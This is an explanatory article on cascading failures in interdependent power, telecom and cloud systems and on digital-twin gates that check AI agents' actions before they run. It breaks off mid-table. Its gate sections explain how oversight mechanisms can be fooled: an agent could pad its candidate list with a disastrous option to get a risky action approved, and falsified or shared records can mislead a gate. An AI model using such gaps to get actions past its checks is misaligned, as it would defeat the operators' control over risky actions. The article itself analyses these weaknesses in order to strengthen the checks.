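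The plateau also begins only after the damage has started, so it can't help a checker decide whether to approve an action. It might help an operator decide to stop a cascade, if there is time. The theory measures time in rounds of failure, and a round might take hours if routers fail when their batteries run down, or a fraction of a second if relays disconnect overloaded lines.

A check made before the action would be more useful. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) proposes choosing a small random share of nodes as observers, counting how many nodes can reach at least one of them, then adding a few more observers and measuring how much the count rises. In a healthy network, the first observers cover the giant component, so new ones add little. Near the threshold, the network has many separate clusters of moderate size, and each new observer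 may cover another one.

They call this rate of increase the *susceptibility* and show that it rises strongly before both gradual and abrupt collapses, including in networks with dependency links. An operator could calculate the susceptibility on a map of the network before and after a simulated action. A sharp rise would be a good reason to look more closely. However, the derivation uses large random networks, and an operator would first need to learn what values are normal for their own network.

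### Laboratory experiments

Researchers can't test the theory by pushing a real power grid and telecom network towards collapse. According to Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, this is why the theory had no controlled test until physicists built coupled networks out of superconductors, materials that lose their electrical resistance when cold.

Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024), in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, stacked two thin superconducting networks with a layer between them that blocked electricity but let heat through. Current within each network represented ordinary links, and heat passing between the networks represented dependencies. When a segment loses its superconductivity, it gives off heat, which can make a segment in the other network lose its superconductivity too.

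The team switched the current to just below a critical value and measured the resistance as the networks became superconducting. The resistance barely changed for thousands of seconds, then suddenly fell to zero. Individual segments interact within a millionth of a second, so the delay must have come from a long chain of small changes. The average branching factor was one at the critical current, and the length of the plateau grew with the cube root of the number of segments, as the theory predicts. Small samples changed gradually because they gave off too little heat to couple the networks strongly.

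The 2025 review *Multilayer network science* treats the superconducting experiments as confirmation of the predicted abrupt change. The experiments are good evidence that coupling can cause abrupt change in two systems that would each change gradually on their own. But they provide no evidence about where the threshold lies for a power grid, which has different physics and people working to prevent its collapse.

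Later work suggests that a single network can behave this way too, without separate layers. *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) reports an abrupt change and a plateau within a single superconducting network, where heat travels between distant parts. The behavior requires a second way for failures to spread. One company's network could also have such a hidden path, as Facebook's did through its name servers.

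In *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026) varied how far the heat spreads, using a computer model calibrated to the experiments. They found the same sequence as in the lattices: a gradual change at short range, a growing hole at intermediate range and an abrupt change throughout the system at long range. But long-range coupling could also make the superconducting state more stable as the material warmed. Heat that spreads further is weaker at each point, whereas the lattice model gives every dependency the same strength regardless of distance. In infrastructure, the effect of distance may similarly depend on whether a failure passes on in full or is shared among many components.

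### Why the thresholds don't transfer to real networks

The theory assumes that a node fails unless it belongs to the giant component. This is reasonable for a router that must reach the rest of the internet, but less so for a power grid, where a section that has split off can keep running if it has enough generation and control equipment. A grid can also collapse from high voltage while its lines are still connected, as happened in Spain. The official explanation of the 2003 Italian blackout doesn't fit the model either.

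*Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) supports this concern with simulated cascades on three standard test grids and the UK grid. It scored each line by its *betweenness*, the share of shortest paths across the network that pass through it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this score identified the lines involved in cascades with an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.71 on the test grids, but only 0.59 on the UK grid, which has many alternative paths.

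The betweenness of the first line to fail predicted the amount of unserved demand even less well, with correlations ranging from −0.10 to 0.29 across grids. The paper attributes this to the loads on the lines and the way protective equipment responds. A checker that judged an action only by the affected line's position would often underestimate or overestimate the harm.

Simulations of coupled power and communication networks don't always produce a jump either. In the weather scenarios that Graham and colleagues simulated, communication failures generally increased in proportion to the damaged area, without a runaway collapse. Their model follows recorded dependencies between components, so it may leave out some of the fragmentation that drives a percolation cascade. The results are therefore weak evidence against the theory, but they suggest that interdependence doesn't make a jump inevitable.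 *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) uses the same type of dependency model and warns that network structure alone can mislead, because failures also spread through operational dependencies.

Another problem is that an exact threshold exists only for infinitely large networks. If each of 300 nodes survives independently with probability 0.61, the share that survives will usually be between 0.55 and 0.67, so the same average risk can leave the pair on either side of the threshold. With 10,000 nodes, the range narrows to about 0.60 to 0.62. Many regional grids are closer in size to 300 nodes than to 10,000.

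Engineers also design networks to survive particular failures, and attach backups to the most important nodes. This could make a real system much safer than a random one with the same average degree, but could also leave the system vulnerable to a failure the designers never considered. Radicchi's method accounts for some of this design because it uses the actual links of both networks, although it still assumes that failures are random and that partners depend fully on each other.

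For a checker, 2.4554/*k* is a worked example, not an operating limit. A better use of percolation is to simulate removing nodes from the company's own map, with and without the proposed action, and measure how much sooner the working share drops sharply with the action. This comparison can flag an action that uses up an unusual amount of the margin, even when nobody knows exactly where the real threshold is.

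## Choosing a model of how failures spread

Percolation models cover only failures in which a component stops working because it has lost its connection to the rest of the network. But infrastructure can also fail with every connection in place. A power line can overload, repeated requests can overwhelm a computer service, and one bad record can disable thousands of machines at once. Each mechanism needs its own model, and a checker that uses the wrong one may classify a helpful change as harmful.

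### Overload on parallel lines

Suppose lines A, B and C carry 700 MW from a group of power stations to a city by different routes. Engineers often estimate how the power divides with the *DC approximation*, which Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, derive from the full equations:

flow on a line = phase angle between its ends ÷ reactance of the line

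Reactance measures how strongly a line opposes alternating current. All three lines join the same two places, so the phase angle is the same for each, and a line with half the reactance carries twice the power.

| | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reactance | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Limit | 500 MW | 450 MW | 500 MW |
| Flow with all lines working | 400 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| Flow after A fails | – | 467 MW | 233 MW |
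| Flow after A and B fail | – | – | 700 MW |

When A fails, B exceeds its limit by 17 MW. If B then disconnects, C has to carry 200 MW more than its limit, and the city soon loses all its power.

Switching off line A would pass a connectivity check because two lines still reach the city. It would also pass a check of total remaining capacity, since B and C can carry 950 MW between them. Both checks would be wrong because operators can't choose how the power divides between the lines. But if operators cut the city's demand by 25 MW before B disconnects, the city still receives 675 MW, of which B carries exactly 450 MW.

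Lines A and B may be far apart. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the same study, reports that many successive failures in the 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart. The evidence on distance is mixed, however. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) reviews a study in which the components closest to the first failure tended to fail first, but that study measured distance along the network's weighted paths. A blast radius drawn as a circle on a map could still leave out line B.

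The order of failures also affects the result in an overload model, though not in a connectivity model. Some overload models disconnect one overloaded line, recalculate the flows and repeat, while others disconnect every overloaded line at once. Valdez and colleagues report that the two rules produce different patterns of blackout sizes. An overload model therefore needs the delay on each relay as well as the limit on each line.

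The DC approximation holds voltage at its normal level and ignores reactive power, which Korkali and colleagues admit is "not a particularly good assumption". A checker that relied on this approximation could not have predicted the Iberian blackout, which spread through high voltage.

### When a communication network helps the grid

Operators can make the 25 MW cut only if the communication network lets them see the overload and send commands to the right equipment. The network can therefore stop a cascade as well as spread one, but percolation models include only the spreading.

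Korkali and colleagues tested how much this matters using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines and transformers. They added a communication network with a similar layout and varied the *coupling*, the share of grid nodes connected to it. They then disabled a random 5 percent of the grid's nodes, about 119.

One study compared the percolation model of Buldyrev and colleagues with three models that calculate power flows. In the power-flow models, a control centre collects measurements once a minute from every node it can reach, then calculates the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve any overloads. The models differ in how a failure crosses from one network to the other.

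| Model | When a grid node loses power | When a communication node fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation | Its communication partner can fail too | Its grid partner can fail too | Harmful |
| Ideal | Its communication node keeps working | Does not happen | Helpful |
| Intermediate | Its communication node may fail; losing half the local demand gives a 50% chance | The control centre loses the node, but local controls still work | Helpful |
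| Vulnerable | As in the intermediate model | Generators and customers at the node disconnect at once | Harmful |

For the power-flow models, the main measure was the probability that the grid still served more than half of its demand after the cascade, estimated from 1,000 random failures. This probability rose steadily with coupling in the ideal and intermediate models, where it was highest when every node had a link, and fell steadily in the vulnerable model. Percolation, judged by the size of the giant component, also gave the best result with no coupling. The contrast between percolation and the intermediate model also held for four artificial network layouts.

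The difference comes from the effect of a failed link. In the intermediate model, a node that loses its link falls back on local controls, which are all it would have had without the link. While the link works, it allows small cuts that can prevent large failures. In the vulnerable model, each lost link also removes generators or customers, which unbalances the grid further. Even so, the harm was slight when Korkali and colleagues measured the average demand served instead of the chance of serving half of it.

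The favourable results are probably too optimistic, because the simulated control centre always calculates the best response to the measurements it has, and no command is wrong, late or malicious. An AI agent or a tired operator would do worse. Korkali and colleagues caution that any real pair of networks will behave differently from their simulations.

Network theorists have largely accepted the result but dispute how far it counts against their models. Valdez and colleagues, two of whom (including Buldyrev) helped create the percolation model, agree that coupling makes a grid more robust if a failed control unit leaves its power station running. If the station stops too, coupling does harm, as the percolation model predicts. They also concede that the original model doesn't apply directly to a grid and its control system, partly because splitting a grid into separate islands can stop a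 cascade.

The remaining question about each link is factual, and engineers can often settle it by testing the equipment or looking up its settings. They should ask what happens when the link comes back as well as when it fails. In Chile, the line kept running after the communications module failed but disconnected during the attempt to restore the channel. None of the four models includes a failure like this.

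The router restart from the opening example resembles the intermediate model. A power-flow model without communications would show the same flows before and after the restart, even though nobody could make the 25 MW cut during it.

### Retries that keep a service down

A *metastable failure* continues after its trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) introduced a general framework for these failures, which mostly affect large computer services. The most common kind comes from retries, the repeated requests that programs send when they get no answer.

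In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 10 requests per second and normally received 5. Its clients waited five seconds for an answer, then tried again up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. When the queue could hold 150 requests, the server was still failing half an hour later, but it recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

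The server does worse with the longer queue because a full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear. By the time the server reaches a request, the client has timed out and sent another. Each original request can lead to six attempts, so a load of 5 requests per second can grow to as many as 30, three times what the server can handle. The queue stays full, and the server spends its time on answers that arrive too late. With a limit of 35, the server rejects more requests during the surge, but the ones it accepts wait about 3.5 seconds and are answered in time.

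An agent that saw the server rejecting requests might propose a longer queue. The change would look like an improvement in any test without a surge, but it could turn a ten-minute problem into one that lasts until somebody intervenes.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace metastable failures to components that are stable on their own but disturb one another as they try to recover. A server working through its queue and a client retrying a request are both behaving sensibly, so testing either one alone would reveal no fault. The usual remedy is to cut the load. The researchers found that lengthening the wait between retries also works, though limiting the number of retries isn't enough. They found that handling original requests before retries is better still because it avoids the longer wait.

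*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, proved that in its model a metastable failure requires a feedback loop. In one example, a server handles three requests per round and receives a burst of ten. Each round then brings three retries for the three requests it handles, so the queue never empties, even if no new requests arrive. A loop doesn't guarantee a metastable failure, since an ordinary queue contains one and still drains, but the proof lets engineers start with the loops on their dependency map.

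These failures are common enough to matter. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, identified 22 at 11 organisations and concluded that they caused at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In a shorter article covering 21 failures, Huang and colleagues found that retries sustained more than half. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45 percent, and the failures most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. These figures come from public incident reports, which over-represent severe outages.

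Huang and colleagues also froze a test program for different lengths of time. At high load, even a short freeze caused a lasting failure, while at low load the program recovered from all but very long freezes. A restart that is safe at night may therefore be dangerous at noon, when load is higher, so a checker needs the current load to predict whether a restart is safe.

### One fault in many components

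A *common cause* is a single fault that affects many components at once, such as a faulty update to every router that runs the same software. The simultaneous failures can start a cascade, but they aren't one themselves, because none of them causes another.

Models that remove components at random handle shared faults badly. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 routers run the same software version. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 routers out of 100, so a random simulation would almost never remove those 40 together. The checker has to group them and remove them all at once. To do this, it needs records of software versions, configuration files, security certificates and suppliers, as well as the shared ducts and buildings that network engineers already track.

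Making a change in stages limits the harm. If the company updates one router and waits, it loses one router instead of 40, provided the fault appears during the wait.

### Amazon's cloud in October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 involved both a common cause and a self-sustaining overload. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes it in unusual detail. The outage began in northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

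Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the addresses of working machines. One program writes plans for DynamoDB's DNS records, and three others, in separate data-centre zones, apply them. One of the three was running unusually late with an old plan. Before it started, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but this was no longer true when it applied the plan, so it overwrote a newer one. Another of the three then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB's main regional record empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time.

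Every system that tried to make a new connection through that record failed at once. The three programs ran independently so that one could fail without stopping the others, but they could all change the same record.

Engineers restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m. By then the outage had reached the system that manages AWS's physical servers. This system must keep renewing a temporary claim, called a lease, on each server, and the renewals depend on DynamoDB. Servers already in use kept running, but many leases had expired, and AWS can't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease.

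When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It doesn't use the word "metastable", but the episode fits the definition because the manager still couldn't recover after the database was working again. Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit new work and restart the manager's machines, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

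New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed. Load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, began testing some of them before the settings arrived. The tests alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers repeatedly removed healthy machines and put them back. This also overloaded the testing system and triggered an automatic switch that took more capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the switch at 9:36 a.m.

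The harm spread beyond DynamoDB's users. People who phoned companies that ran their call centres on AWS heard busy tones or silence. For almost three hours, AWS customers could not open a support case to report the problem.

A map of network connections would have predicted none of this, because the account mentions no broken cable or failed router. A good dependency map would have done better, since it would show that the server manager needed the database and the database needed its DNS record. But 82 percent of the outage came after engineers fixed that record, when someone relying on the map would have expected everything to recover soon. To predict the rest, a checker would have needed a model that simulated the recovery from the number of leases, the time each took and the timeout.

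AWS is addressing several of these mechanisms. It turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the bug. It is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, slowing new work when queues grow, and building a test of how the server manager recovers.

### How to choose a model

Engineers should start with the action and the dependency map when choosing a model, rather than with whichever model the company already owns. For each component that the action stops or changes, they can ask what neighboring components would do next.

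| What happens next | Mechanism | Model | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can no longer reach something they need | Lost connection | Percolation, or tracing paths to a source | Links, sources and backups |
| Power or traffic moves to other routes | Overload | Flow calculation, repeated after each failure | Current flows, limits and relay delays |
| Clients or machines try again | Metastable failure | Queue model or simulation | Capacity, load, timeouts, retry rules and queue limits |
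| Similar components fail at the same moment | Common cause | Removal of the whole group | Shared software, records, sites and suppliers |

When lost connections are the main risk, tracing paths often suits a power grid better than measuring the giant component. Banerjee and colleagues describe a model by Parandehgheibi and colleagues in which a substation works if it can reach a generator and a router, and a router works if it can reach a control centre and a substation. Under these rules, a section that has split off can keep running, but only a flow calculation can show whether its generator is large enough.

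More than one row may apply. For the AWS outage, a dependency model would take the empty DNS record as input and predict the expired leases, which would then be the input to a queue model. Isaacs and colleagues have joined models in this way for up to three interdependent services.

Running time also limits the choice of model. For their small example, Isaacs and colleagues report that a mathematical model takes seconds, a simulation takes minutes, and an emulation, which runs a dummy service on real machines, takes hours. They use the fast model to find dangerous settings and the slower ones to check them. The slower models are still worth running because their results can differ. After the surge, retries made up a 20 percent larger fraction of requests in the emulation than in the simulation, and the team had not yet explained why.

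For power grids, the main problem is the number of possible combinations of failures. The Polish grid has 2,886 lines and transformers, which makes about 4.2 million possible pairs of failures. At a tenth of a second each, simulating every pair would take almost five days. But to judge an action that disconnects one line, a checker only needs to simulate the loss of that line together with each possible second failure. That takes 2,885 runs, or about five minutes, which would be fast enough for planned maintenance but too slow for an emergency.

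When two models disagree, finding and checking the assumption that separates them makes more sense than averaging their results, because a forecast halfway between "no effect" and "collapse" may describe an outcome that could not happen. In the Polish study, the models differed in what they assumed a grid node does when its communication link fails. The grid company can answer this for a particular substation. If nobody can find out in time, the forecast should use the more harmful result unless there is good evidence against it.

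### Predictors trained on simulated cascades

A learned predictor could produce the slow models' results faster. Researchers simulate thousands of cascades, then train a program to predict the outcomes of new ones without simulating them. *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks* (2025) notes that most such work covers a single network, such as a power grid.

*A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks* (Roy and Hylviu, 2026) describes a predictor trained on simulated failures in a standard 118-node power grid and a communication network, with 446 components in all. Each of the 10,446 simulated cases began with one to four failures. The predictor was about 158 times faster than the simulator and ranked new cases in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.849, where 1 is a perfect match.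 Removing information about the links between the two networks lowered the correlation to 0.799, which suggests that checking the networks together adds information that the other features don't supply.

It did much worse on the cases that matter most. Of the 5 percent of cases it rated most severe, only 36.5 percent were among the simulator's worst 5 percent. In two other samples from the same grid, the figures were 25.6 and 46.2 percent. Guessing would get only 5 percent right, but a company that simulated only the flagged cases would still miss most of the worst ones.

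The predictor also ranked one measuring device 247th in importance, although the simulator ranked it fourth. The device had no links in the network map that the predictor used. The predictor found three of the ten most important components, while a simple rule that counted each component's links and added points for gateways between the networks found five. Roy and Hylviu recommend using the predictor only for broad screening and the simulator for the final check.

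All these tests used the grid on which the predictor was trained. Prediction is harder on an unfamiliar grid, and an agent can create one by switching lines or changing how they connect. In *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention*, Zhou, Li and Lu (2026) point out that earlier cascade predictors of this type work on only one grid. They trained a model on several grids and applied it to others without retraining, and it identified more vulnerable lines than two standard measures of a line's importance. However, the model still needs examples of cascades on the new grid, and it ranks lines by their general exposure to cascades rather than judging a particular action.

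*Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 99.6 percent on data from a different simulator, with no change to the predictor's design. That is weaker evidence of transfer, because a predictor can need retraining even when its design stays the same. The benchmark grid also had only 24 nodes.

Even a predictor that works on every grid would miss whatever its training data leaves out. If the simulator uses the DC approximation, the predictor learns nothing about high voltage, and if the simulator has no retries, the predictor can't learn that a service may stay down after the trigger of its failure is gone. Modelers therefore still need to choose the right mechanism first, even when a predictor is highly accurate against a simulator.

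## Simulating an AI action before it runs

A company can use a failure model to check an AI agent's action before it runs. The check requires a *gate*, a mechanism outside the agent that lets an action run, blocks it or passes it to a human. A *simulation gate* tries the action on a *digital twin* before deciding. The twin is a simulated copy of the real system that uses the system's records and measurements. Researchers have recently built simulation gates for cloud applications, power grids and telecom networks. In tests, the gates prevented much of the harm that their twins could represent.

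### From proposal to verdict

In the router example, the agent would first submit a *typed action*, a structured command from a fixed list, such as "restart, router 12, four minutes". Software can simulate such a command reliably, which is much harder with free text or a program the agent has just written. The gate then loads the system's current state, applies the restart to the twin, calculates what changes and compares the result with the limits the company has set.

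Suppose the substation controls lines A, B and C from the earlier overload example. With separate telecom and grid twins, the restart would pass the checks in both. A joint twin would mark the substation's remote controls as unavailable for four minutes and test the loss of each line during that time. If line A failed, line B would overload, and nobody could quickly cut demand to relieve it, because staff would need 50 minutes to reach the substation.

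Whether this should block the restart depends on how long line B can carry the overload. If it can carry it for 15 minutes, like the San Bernardino line in Switzerland, the operators could wait for the router to return and then make the cut. If a relay would disconnect the line after one minute, the restart should wait until someone is at the substation.

Deciding whether to run an action requires limits chosen by people as well as a prediction of its effects. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) write that a twin can estimate what an action will do but can't by itself determine whether the action should run under current conditions. They also warn that an approval can become invalid when those conditions change, as happened to the check on the old DNS plan in the AWS outage. They propose recording the assumptions behind each approval and monitoring them.

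### GuardedAct and repairs to a cloud application

GuardedAct screens repairs that a language model proposes by simulating them before they run. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested it on a sample social network running on 30 *pods*, the units in which a cloud platform starts and stops programs. They ran 500 trials, 100 for each of five kinds of fault: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an unstable network connection.

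The language model could propose five types of action: restart a service, move work off it, shift traffic, limit requests or restore an earlier configuration. The twin was made of simple stand-ins for the services, connected like the real ones. It replayed the last five minutes of measurements, applied the proposed action and tracked the effects for 60 simulated seconds.

GuardedAct then calculated the action's blast radius, *B*:

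B(a) = Σₛ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service *s* within three links of the one action *a* targets. The weight *w* is the service's request rate on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the fraction of the simulated minute in which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50 percent longer than before or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. If an action degrades a service of weight 1.0 for 30 seconds and another of weight 0.4 for 15 seconds, the blast radius is 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6.

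A second formula combines the blast radius with how easily people can undo the action:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a))

*RC* is the "rollback confidence", and *B_max* is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions for the same incident. The reversibility score *r* depends only on the type of action and ranges from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for restoring a configuration. The action runs automatically if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise goes to a human.

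| Result | Language model acts directly | Fixed rules | Typed actions, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Previously unaffected services harmed | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to humans | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

GuardedAct reduced collateral damage from 25.6 to 5.2 percent. More than half of that reduction came from restricting the model to five types of action, which requires no simulation. The simulation and the gate accounted for the remaining nine percentage points, partly by sending 35 percent of actions to humans.

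GuardedAct's average recovery time probably excludes human review. It was 8.8 seconds longer than with typed actions alone, and the simulation took an average of 8.2 seconds, which leaves almost no time for a person to review a third of the actions.

When Cai and colleagues kept the simulation but removed the gate, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, leaving it lower than with typed actions and no simulation. They attribute the drop to risky actions that ran unchecked, but the version without simulation had no gate either, so its higher recovery is hard to explain.

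### Three links and sixty seconds

Cai and colleagues limited the calculation to three links because effects further away made up less than 2 percent of the degradation in a pilot study. This sensibly saves time on their test application, but a rare, long cascade may barely change an average. In the AWS outage, the load balancers were four links from the empty DNS record, by way of the database, the server manager and the new virtual machines, so a three-link calculation would have left them out.

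The one-minute limit could hide even more harm, because GuardedAct would assign none to a failure that began in the second minute. The overloaded server that Isaacs and colleagues simulated was still failing half an hour after its load returned to normal, and a mobile mast may run for hours before its battery is empty.

Weighting services by their traffic causes a different error by understating some serious failures. Emergency calls make up a tiny share of a phone network's traffic, so a failure like the one at Optus would barely change the blast radius. A company could give more weight to services that people's lives depend on. Those weights would only help with services on the dependency map, though, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the map is complete.

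### Comparing an action with the worst alternative

Dividing by *B_max* makes an action's score depend on which other actions the language model generated. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 2.0 in two different incidents. The numbers are invented, but the scores follow from the published formula.

| | Restart's blast radius | Largest blast radius among the candidates | Restart's rollback confidence | Verdict |
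|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 | Goes to a human |
| Incident 2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 | Runs automatically |

The restart does the same harm in both incidents, but it runs in the second only because the agent also suggested something much worse. The agent writes the list of candidates, so it could get dangerous options approved, even unintentionally, by adding a disastrous one.

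The formula can also be too strict. If a restart is the only candidate, its blast radius is *B_max* and its score is 0.10, so it goes to a human even if it would disturb almost nothing.

By contrast, restoring an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.90 and always runs, however large its blast radius. This exception is risky because an old configuration may no longer suit the rest of the system.

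A fixed limit would solve the first two problems. If the company divided every blast radius by 2.5, for example, the restart would score 0.28 in both incidents. GuardedAct already has some of the data for this, because it compares each action with 50 past incidents to label its risk as low, medium or high, but the published decision rule doesn't use the labels. For configuration changes, the company would also need a maximum blast radius that no reversibility score could override.

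### TwinGridShield and wrong line ratings

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested a gate on a standard power network with 14 nodes, five generators and a total of 20 lines and transformers. An agent can ask to change a generator's output, disconnect a line or cut demand. A digital twin of the grid then calculates the new flows with the DC approximation and checks that the network is still connected, lines and generators are within their limits, and the cuts in demand are not too large. A typical check took 0.2 milliseconds.

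Rafy replaced the language model with a program that chose actions at random. In 500 of the 1,000 trials, Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe action 84 percent of the time, and it proposed 421 unsafe actions. Checking only the format of the commands let all 421 through, because they were all valid. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none.

The perfect score is limited evidence that the gate catches unsafe actions, because the same grid model determined which actions counted as unsafe. Rafy says the score shows only that the software follows its own rules. A better test measured the share of unsafe actions the gate approved when it was given wrong information about the grid.

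| Size of error | Random errors in measured demand | Line ratings too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Random errors in demand partly cancel out because some values are too high and others too low, but the errors in the ratings were all in the same direction. If the records list a line at 500 MW but it can carry only 400 MW, the gate will approve any action that leaves between 400 and 500 MW on the line. A company could lower every rating in the model as a precaution, but the gate would then block some safe actions wherever the original ratings were right.

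TwinGridShield's model uses a DC approximation, which ignores voltage and reactive power. The model also doesn't account for rapid changes, cascades or outdated records of the network's layout. It checks the grid after one action but doesn't simulate a second failure. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes an earlier system that tries a fix in a simulated grid, checks that it hasn't caused new violations and undoes it there if the grid is no better. Both systems cover only the power system.

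### When the agent and the gate share a wrong record

A gate adds little protection if it relies on the same wrong records as the agent. A hospital has the same problem if its second internet link runs through the same duct as its first.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured this problem in a simulated distribution network of 123 nodes with 26 solar installations. Some installations were held below full output, and the gate had to decide whether they could produce more without pushing the voltage above 105 percent of its normal value. Xia hid the network's true state from the gate and introduced ordinary mistakes into the operator's records.

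The table shows how many unsafe requests each of two gates approved. The ordinary gate used the operator's records and a standard test for inconsistent data. The other gate also used readings from customers' electricity meters and a small trial of the action.

| Mistake in the records | Ordinary gate | With meters and a trial |
|---|---|---|
| A solar unit listed on the wrong phase (one of the three live conductors) | 42% | 12% |
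| A line whose impedance is higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| A solar unit's voltage control recorded as on when it is off | 12% | 3% |
| A voltage regulator's setting recorded one step too low | 14% | 1% |

When the records were correct, the ordinary gate approved only 3 percent of unsafe requests. Its test for inconsistent data also caught larger mistakes, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, but the gate then rejected every safe request too until someone corrected the record.

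The better gate reads meters where the predicted voltage rise is largest. Suppose the gate estimates from the records that the voltage at one house is 1.038 times normal and that the request will raise it by 0.008. The total of 1.046 is below the limit of 1.05. But if the meter reads 1.045, the total is 1.053 and the gate rejects the request. If the totals based on meter readings are within the limit, the gate allows a quarter or half of the increase and compares the measured change with the predicted one. This comparison can reveal a model error that a single voltage reading would not.

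Mistakes about phases remained the hardest to catch because the meters weren't fully independent. The operator's records also listed each meter's phase, so one wrong label could make both the model and the interpretation of the reading wrong.

With correct records, the extra checks led the better gate to reject 22 percent of safe requests, compared with 3 percent for the ordinary gate. Xia chose requests very close to the voltage limit, so the checks would block fewer safe requests in normal use. Reading meters on demand also takes minutes. An operator can test some actions in part, such as by releasing a quarter of a solar plant's extra output, but others, such as restarting a router, can't be divided this way.

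Deliberately falsified data misled the ordinary gate far more often than accidental mistakes did, and independent readings prevented most of those wrong approvals.

Xia also tested three of Anthropic's Claude models as the agent. Even without a gate, they chose to read the meters in at least 89 percent of runs. When the records listed the wrong phase, 5 of their 69 unsafe requests ended in a voltage violation, compared with 13 of 23 for a simple script that trusted the records. Applying the better gate to the models' decisions reduced the 5 violations to 1. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a capable agent can notice some bad records if it has access to other evidence. In a later test, Xia gave two of the models the gate as a tool. Forcing them to use it did not reduce violations, because they already used it nearly every time and almost all the remaining violations came from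 actions the gate had approved.

For the router restart, asking the grid company's control room which links it is using would be better than looking up the router in a second copy of the telecom company's inventory, which would not count as independent evidence.

### Keeping a twin in step with the real network

*OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) found that the base-station software on a test 5G network could report that it had changed a setting when it had not. A gate that relied on such a report would start its next simulation from the wrong state, so it should compare its prediction with new measurements after every action.

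OpenTwin uses live measurements to correct its twin of a mobile radio network. In simulations, this reduced the typical error from 14–35 percent to 3–7 percent, depending on the size of the network. But when Zhang and colleagues searched for settings that reproduced the measurements better, only about 4 of 11 numerical settings moved closer to their true values. Different settings can produce the same measurements, so a twin may match today's traffic well and still mispredict what happens after a change.

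OpenTwin uses its recent errors to calculate a range of likely outcomes for an action, and approves the action only if the whole range is safe. The operator sets a limit on the long-run rate of unsafe approvals. With a 5 percent limit, the actual rate was 0.16 percent in the worst scenario tested. However, OpenTwin was very cautious. Even with a 30 percent limit, it approved only 47 percent of safe actions and achieved 40 percent of the possible energy savings.

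The guarantee covers only what the operator defines as safe, which in these tests meant limits on each cell's load and on signal quality. Putting a cell to sleep could meet both limits and still cut off a device at a substation.

### Language models as predictors

Building a twin takes time and data, so some researchers ask a language model to predict an action's consequences instead. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this method in two simulated environments, one with office-style digital tasks and one with household tasks. In the strictest version, a language model checked each proposed action and could block it until the agent revised it. The agent and the predictor were the same model.

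The table shows how much the results changed compared with no prediction, in percentage points or points on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Safety on digital tasks | Completion of digital tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
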